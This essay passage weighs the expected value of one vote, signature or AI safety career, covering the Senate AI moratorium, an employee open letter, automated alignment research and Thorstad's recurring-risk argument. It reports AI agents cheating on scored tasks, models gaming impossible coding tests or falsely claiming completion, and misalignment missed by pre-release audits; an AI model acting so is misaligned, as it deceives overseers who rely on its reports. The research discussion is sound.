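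Blackburn's decision is therefore a better guide than the 99–1 vote to whether a campaigner's phone call or briefing could have mattered. To take invented numbers, suppose there was a 30% chance that the moratorium's fate depended on her, and that one group's arguments made her 10 percentage points more likely to withdraw. That group would then have had a 3% chance of deciding the outcome. Better estimates would have to come from people who took part in the talks.

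The third link is uncertain even after a victory like this. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the Senate's vote may only have delayed the attempt to block those laws.

### One more signature

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Unlike an election or a Senate vote, an open letter has no threshold that decides the outcome, because no number of signatures obliges a company or a government to act.

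One more signature can still make a difference in expectation, for the same reason that a vote can when courts settle close elections. Suppose the letter as a whole raises the chance of a policy change by one percentage point. Each signature then raises that chance by 1 in 110,000 on average. A signature that takes the total past a thousand may add more than most, because journalists can then write "more than a thousand employees".

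If returns are logarithmic, as in the estimates for safety work, the next signature raises the chance of the policy change by only about 1 in 770,000. If the policy change would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, that signature cuts the risk by 1 in 77 million. Both percentage-point figures are assumptions, with even weaker evidence behind them than Neyman's figures have.

Who signs a petition can matter more than how many people sign. A company can ignore a few dozen employees out of thousands more easily than half of the team that trains its models. Unlike a secret ballot, a signature may also persuade colleagues to sign, since people feel safer when others have gone first. If each signature leads to half of another on average, and each new one does the same, one person's decision to sign adds two signatures in total.

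Signing a petition takes a minute, but it may damage a person's standing with their employer. This risk makes signing a greater personal sacrifice than voting, and it makes a signature more convincing evidence of what employees believe.

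## Where voting and AI safety work differ

The inputs to the formula for a vote, ½ × *f*(½) × (*N*/*n*) × *b*, are much better supported than those to the formula for safety work, 1.44 × *r* × (*N*/*K*) × *b*. In the safety formula, *r* (the cut in risk from doubling the field), *K* (the number of people already in the field) and *b* are all uncertain, and the result may not even be positive.

### No past catastrophes to count

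The height of an election forecast at 50% comes from polls and past results, and people can check it against records such as Mulligan and Hunter's 56,000 elections. Its counterpart in safety work, *r*, can't be checked this way because no AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no record of how much work is enough to avert one.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) is an example of how people choose numbers for the effect of AI safety work. It starts from a 50% risk and estimates that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, and that solving the whole problem would take about 50 years. These two figures are the same estimate, because a 50% risk that falls by one point a year reaches zero after 50 years. If the initial risk were 5%, the same 50 years would imply a reduction of a tenth of a point per year.

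Asking more people doesn't settle how large the risk is. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses two estimates of an annual extinction risk that isn't specific to AI. Superforecasters, who have good records on short-term questions, put it at 0.00016%, while experts in the field put it 24 times as high, at 0.00385%. Election forecasters who disagreed that much about how often races end within 100 votes could check past results, but there are no past results to check for extinction.

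In 1998, Gelman, King and Boscardin estimated the chance of an event that had never occurred, a tied state deciding a presidential election, by breaking it into parts and using data on each one. A defender of the safety estimates can cite this as a precedent, and some parts of the AI problem are measurable too, such as how often a test catches deception in a current model. But nobody has data on the step from a model's behaviour in tests to a catastrophe.

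The defender can also average over the uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks that doubling the field is equally likely to cut the risk by 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percentage point. The average is 0.37 points, so one more person in a field of 10,000 cuts the risk by about 0.5 in a million and saves about 4,400 people alive today in expectation. The middle guess alone would give 1,200. Averaging is the right way to handle this uncertainty, but 90% of the average comes from the most optimistic guess. A critic can fairly ask why that guess deserves a third of the probability, and the defender will have no data to justify it.

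### No limit on the work required

Ord's lower bound on the chance of a tie removes the need for a detailed forecast in voting but not in AI safety, because its proof relies on vote share being limited to between 0% and 100%. The proof spreads the underdog's chance of winning over the possible vote totals on a side of the tie without a peak, and there are only *N*/2 of those because of that limit.

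The work needed to avert a catastrophe can't go below zero either, but it has no known upper limit. It might be 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person working for a year), ten million, or more than humanity could ever do. Suppose 5,000 people will work on AI safety for ten years, which makes 50,000 person-years, and consider three beliefs about how much is needed.

| Belief about the work required | Chance that 50,000 person-years are enough | Chance that one more person-year makes the difference | Present lives saved by ten more person-years |
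|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any amount up to 100,000 person-years | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 820,000 |
| Equally likely to be any amount up to 10 million person-years | 0.5% | 1 in 10 million | 8,200 |
| Either already met or out of reach, with equal probability | 50% | Near zero | Near zero |

The 10,000-person example corresponds to the middle row, since a 1% probability spread over 100,000 person-years also gives 1 in 10 million for each.

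People who hold the beliefs in the top and bottom rows agree that the risk of catastrophe is 50%, but one thinks an extra year of work is extremely valuable and the other thinks it is worthless. Two voters with single-peaked election forecasts couldn't disagree in this way, because if both give the underdog a 50% chance, both must put *d* at 1/*N* or higher. Thornley's point that a high risk doesn't establish that one person can affect it therefore has no counterpart in an even election.

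The belief in the bottom row has two peaks, like the forecasts that Liron and Enoch use against Barnett. In elections, such forecasts require a bloc of voters of known size. They are more natural in AI safety, because someone may well think that either ordinary engineering will make AI systems safe or the problem is too hard for anyone to solve.

A single peak isn't enough to restore Ord's bound, either. If the peak is above 50,000 person-years, the proof can use the amounts below 50,000, which are limited in number. If there is a 50% chance that 50,000 person-years are enough, the next one has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive. But if the peak is at zero, because there is a good chance that no special effort is needed, the proof has to use the amounts above 50,000. Those have no upper limit, so the remaining probability can be spread over them as thinly as one likes, and the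 proof gives no minimum chance.

A defender of Ord's argument might answer that the amount of extra work is limited in practice, since only so many people can work on the problem before advanced AI arrives. Suppose they could do at most a million more person-years, and there is a 10% chance that some amount of extra work in that range would be enough to avoid the catastrophe. If smaller amounts are at least as likely as larger ones to be the minimum needed, the next person-year has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of making the difference. This version of the argument is valid, but it uses the 10% where the voting argument uses the underdog's chance of winning, and there are no polls or betting markets from which to estimate the 10%.

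Only someone nearly certain of the bottom row can also treat the chance as zero. Ten years of work needs to cut the risk by just 1 in 20 million to match GiveWell's charities. Someone who mostly believes the bottom row would still reach that level by giving the top row a probability of 0.05%, or the middle row 5%. It would be hard to defend being confident that the top row's chance of being right is below 0.05%, but just as hard to defend choosing 0.05% over a figure a hundred times smaller. Monton makes this objection to small probabilities in general.

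### Work that makes things worse

A vote for a candidate adds one to that candidate's total. The voter may have picked the wrong candidate, which is why the value of a vote is multiplied by 2*q* − 1. People who work on AI safety, however, can have the right goal and still make a catastrophe more likely, by speeding up AI development or by making a dangerous system look safe. This lowers *d* in the formula and can make it negative.

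People have long argued about whether this happens often. In 2025, a commenter on David Mathers's forum post *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* described widespread disagreement over whether accelerating "safe" AI research increases or reduces the risk. An older dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models better behaved, but also more useful and so easier to sell.

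Wei Dai stated the worry in general form in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). Dai distinguishes legible problems, which company leaders and policymakers can understand, from illegible ones, which are obscure or fall into a common blind spot. Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see that a problem is unsolved, so solving a legible problem makes them more likely to release the system while illegible problems remain.

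Whether solving a legible problem does harm depends on how likely that problem, if left unsolved, is to stop a company from releasing the system. Suppose a system has one legible problem and one illegible problem. Releasing it with both carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, while releasing it with the legible problem solved carries a 10% chance.

| How often leaders hold back a system with a visible problem | Risk if the legible problem stays unsolved | Risk if researchers solve it |
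|---|---|---|
| 9 times in 10 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 times in 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 times in 10 | 24% | 10% |

The researchers' success adds seven percentage points to the risk in the top row and removes 14 in the bottom row. The best reply to Dai is that competition makes the bottom row more realistic, because a company that expects a rival to release a similar system may release its own despite a known problem. Also, in the table, a system that leaders hold back is never released. They would probably release it later, so a delay is useful mainly if someone spends it looking for the illegible problem.

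*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* describes a split between people who suspect that highly legible safety work has negative expected value and people who still think it is valuable. Dai wants more people to work on illegible problems, at least initially by making them legible. In the example, making such a problem legible would give leaders a second reason to hold the system back. A comment on a related post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, says that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems, except when people help their colleagues see the illegible ones.

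False assurance is a danger even when nobody is in a hurry. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and each generation of agents helps to assess the next. They argue that the final assessment, an estimate of the chance that the new system is secretly pursuing its own aim, could be disastrously overconfident even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

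One of their reasons is that researchers can't safely test whether an advanced system would do serious harm if it could, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and have to judge how much those prove. Another reason is that pieces of evidence can share a flaw. Suppose a dangerous system has a 30% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about 1 in 170,000. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance is still 30%. An assessor who wrongly assumes the tests are independent will be far too confident that the system is safe, even though every individual result is correct.

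Most sciences survive mistakes like this because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. The idea lasted until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905, and believing in it did little harm. But if a safety assessment is overoptimistic, the catastrophe itself could expose the mistake.

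A milder failure has already happened. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It is mildly encouraging that the company found this gap and has since added tests for the behaviour in question. But it found the gap through incidents that were small enough to learn from, and the first sign of a worse problem may not be small.

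Harm of this kind can easily cancel the benefit. Suppose a project has a 2 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe, and its chance of causing one could be anything from zero to 3 in a million. If every value in that range is equally likely, the project reduces the risk by 0.5 in a million on average, which still saves an expected 4,100 or so people alive today. If the range goes up to 4 in a million, the average reduction is zero. A defender can reasonably reply that people don't have to choose projects at random, and that someone who avoids work whose main effect is to make AI products more useful should do better than average, though this requires good judgement about which projects those are.

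### Contributions that someone else could make

Every vote counts the same, and if a voter stays home, nobody else casts that vote. If someone doesn't take a job in AI safety, another applicant may do it instead, and now an AI system may too.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could train bad behaviour out of a language model, which is one part of a safety researcher's job. It covered ten kinds of failure that existing tests can measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and inventing claims that a source doesn't support.

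For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, picked a method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and all five agents could see the score before trying again. The score was the share of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance that the method closed. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

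According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a test the agents hadn't been working towards, and they still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods for the same tests. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers received.

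The contest favored the agents, who made roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure and learned from the results, while the researchers had to submit a method without ever seeing it tried. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. On deception, Anthropic's summary compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best of the six. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

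The experiment covers only failures that someone has already learned to measure, and a later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, but later ones might try harder.

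Capable agents increase *K* in the formula. If they did as much work as 90,000 people, a field of 10,000 would in effect have 100,000 members, and one more person would save 1,200 present lives in expectation instead of 12,000. All that extra work would weaken the case for joining, but it would probably make the world safer.

The defender answers that people can move to the work that agents do badly. Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because a fixed test decides whether a method works. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks with no such test, like deciding what to measure or what a body of results implies about a new system. They also cite reasons to check the agents' work. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. If the field is short of good judgement, the relevant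 *K* is the number of people who have it, and cheap agents don't raise that number.

The same prices look better to a donor. At $4 an hour, the $2 million that pays for ten years of one person's work would buy 500,000 hours of an agent's time, 25 times as many hours as the person would work. This comparison leaves out the cost of the chips used for training. It also assumes that the field has enough useful, checkable tasks to fill those hours, which may be the harder condition to meet.

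### A danger that can return

If the better candidate wins an election and governs well for a four-year term, the public keeps most of the benefit even if a worse candidate wins next time. Averting a catastrophe lets life go on, but a later catastrophe would cut that benefit short. The chance of a later catastrophe therefore affects *b*, at least for anyone who counts future generations.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that this effect is much larger than most people who worry about extinction realise. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries in total, counting this one. Halving this century's risk to 10% therefore adds 10% of five centuries, or half a century, to humanity's expected survival.

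Now suppose the risk is 2% in every century. Humanity can then expect 50 centuries if it survives this one, and halving the risk to 1% adds 1% of 50, which is half a century again. If *h* is the risk in each century, *g* is the fraction by which someone cuts it in this century only, and *v* is the value of a century of human life, the gain is

(*g* × *h*) × (*v*/*h*) = *g* × *v*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is, and even removing that risk altogether is worth only one century. If the cut is measured in percentage points, as *d* is, a higher risk makes it less valuable. One point is worth half a century if the risk is 2% and a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

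Economists call a related effect discounting. A constant chance of extinction reduces the weight of later years just as an interest rate does, even for a planner who cares about all generations equally. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) concludes that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. A commenter on Mathers's post similarly argues that if AI is as dangerous as many people think, an asteroid survey may protect humanity for only a few decades before AI makes the survey irrelevant.

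In the illustrative example, one more person working on AI safety saves 150 million lives in expectation if humanity would otherwise last a million years. If the risk stays at 20% a century, the figure is about 74,000.

Assuming that the future will be bigger and better than the present raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If every century has the same value, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth a tenth of a century. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, the same cut is worth half of the present century, and if it grows with the square of that distance, 4.5 times the present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

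Thorstad thinks the most promising solution is the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table gives his figures for the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
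| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value of averting an AI catastrophe is large only if the period of danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Thorstad gives the example of someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and who should do a lot to survive it. If they faced the same chance every day for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would be better off enjoying the time they had.

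Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis is true. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Some of them hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds that argument short of detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a device for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. In a footnote, he sets aside the idea that AI might end the dangerous period by putting one actor in control of all the other risks, because he says it raises too many questions for one paper. For work on AI safety, however, it is the most important of these arguments.

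*Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses that argument. The risk from asteroids or nuclear war builds up as long as humanity is exposed to it, but humanity may face the risk from advanced AI only once, during a dangerous transition. A constant annual risk also has implausible consequences over long periods. At 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern Review on climate change, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The post gives a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign AI system, will permanently secure humanity's survival.

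Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly raises the expected value of surviving this century. Suppose the risk after this century has a 5% chance of falling to 0.1% per century and a 95% chance of staying at 20%. Surviving this century is then worth about 55 centuries instead of five, and one more person in AI safety saves about 800,000 lives in expectation instead of 74,000. With a 0.5% chance, which the post dismisses as too low, surviving is worth about ten centuries. The proposer of the 5% figure describes it as a subjective judgement, so the case for enormous stakes rests on another small probability that nobody can check.

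A defender who counts only people alive today can accept nearly all of Thorstad's argument. If a 20% risk per century continues after the first catastrophe has been averted, someone with 40 years left to live loses about 4% of those years on average, so the value of saving the 12,000 lives in the example hardly changes. The loss is serious only if the danger returns quickly. At a 20% risk every decade, the same person loses about a third of those years, and saving the 12,000 lives is worth about as much as saving 8,000 would be without the continuing risk.
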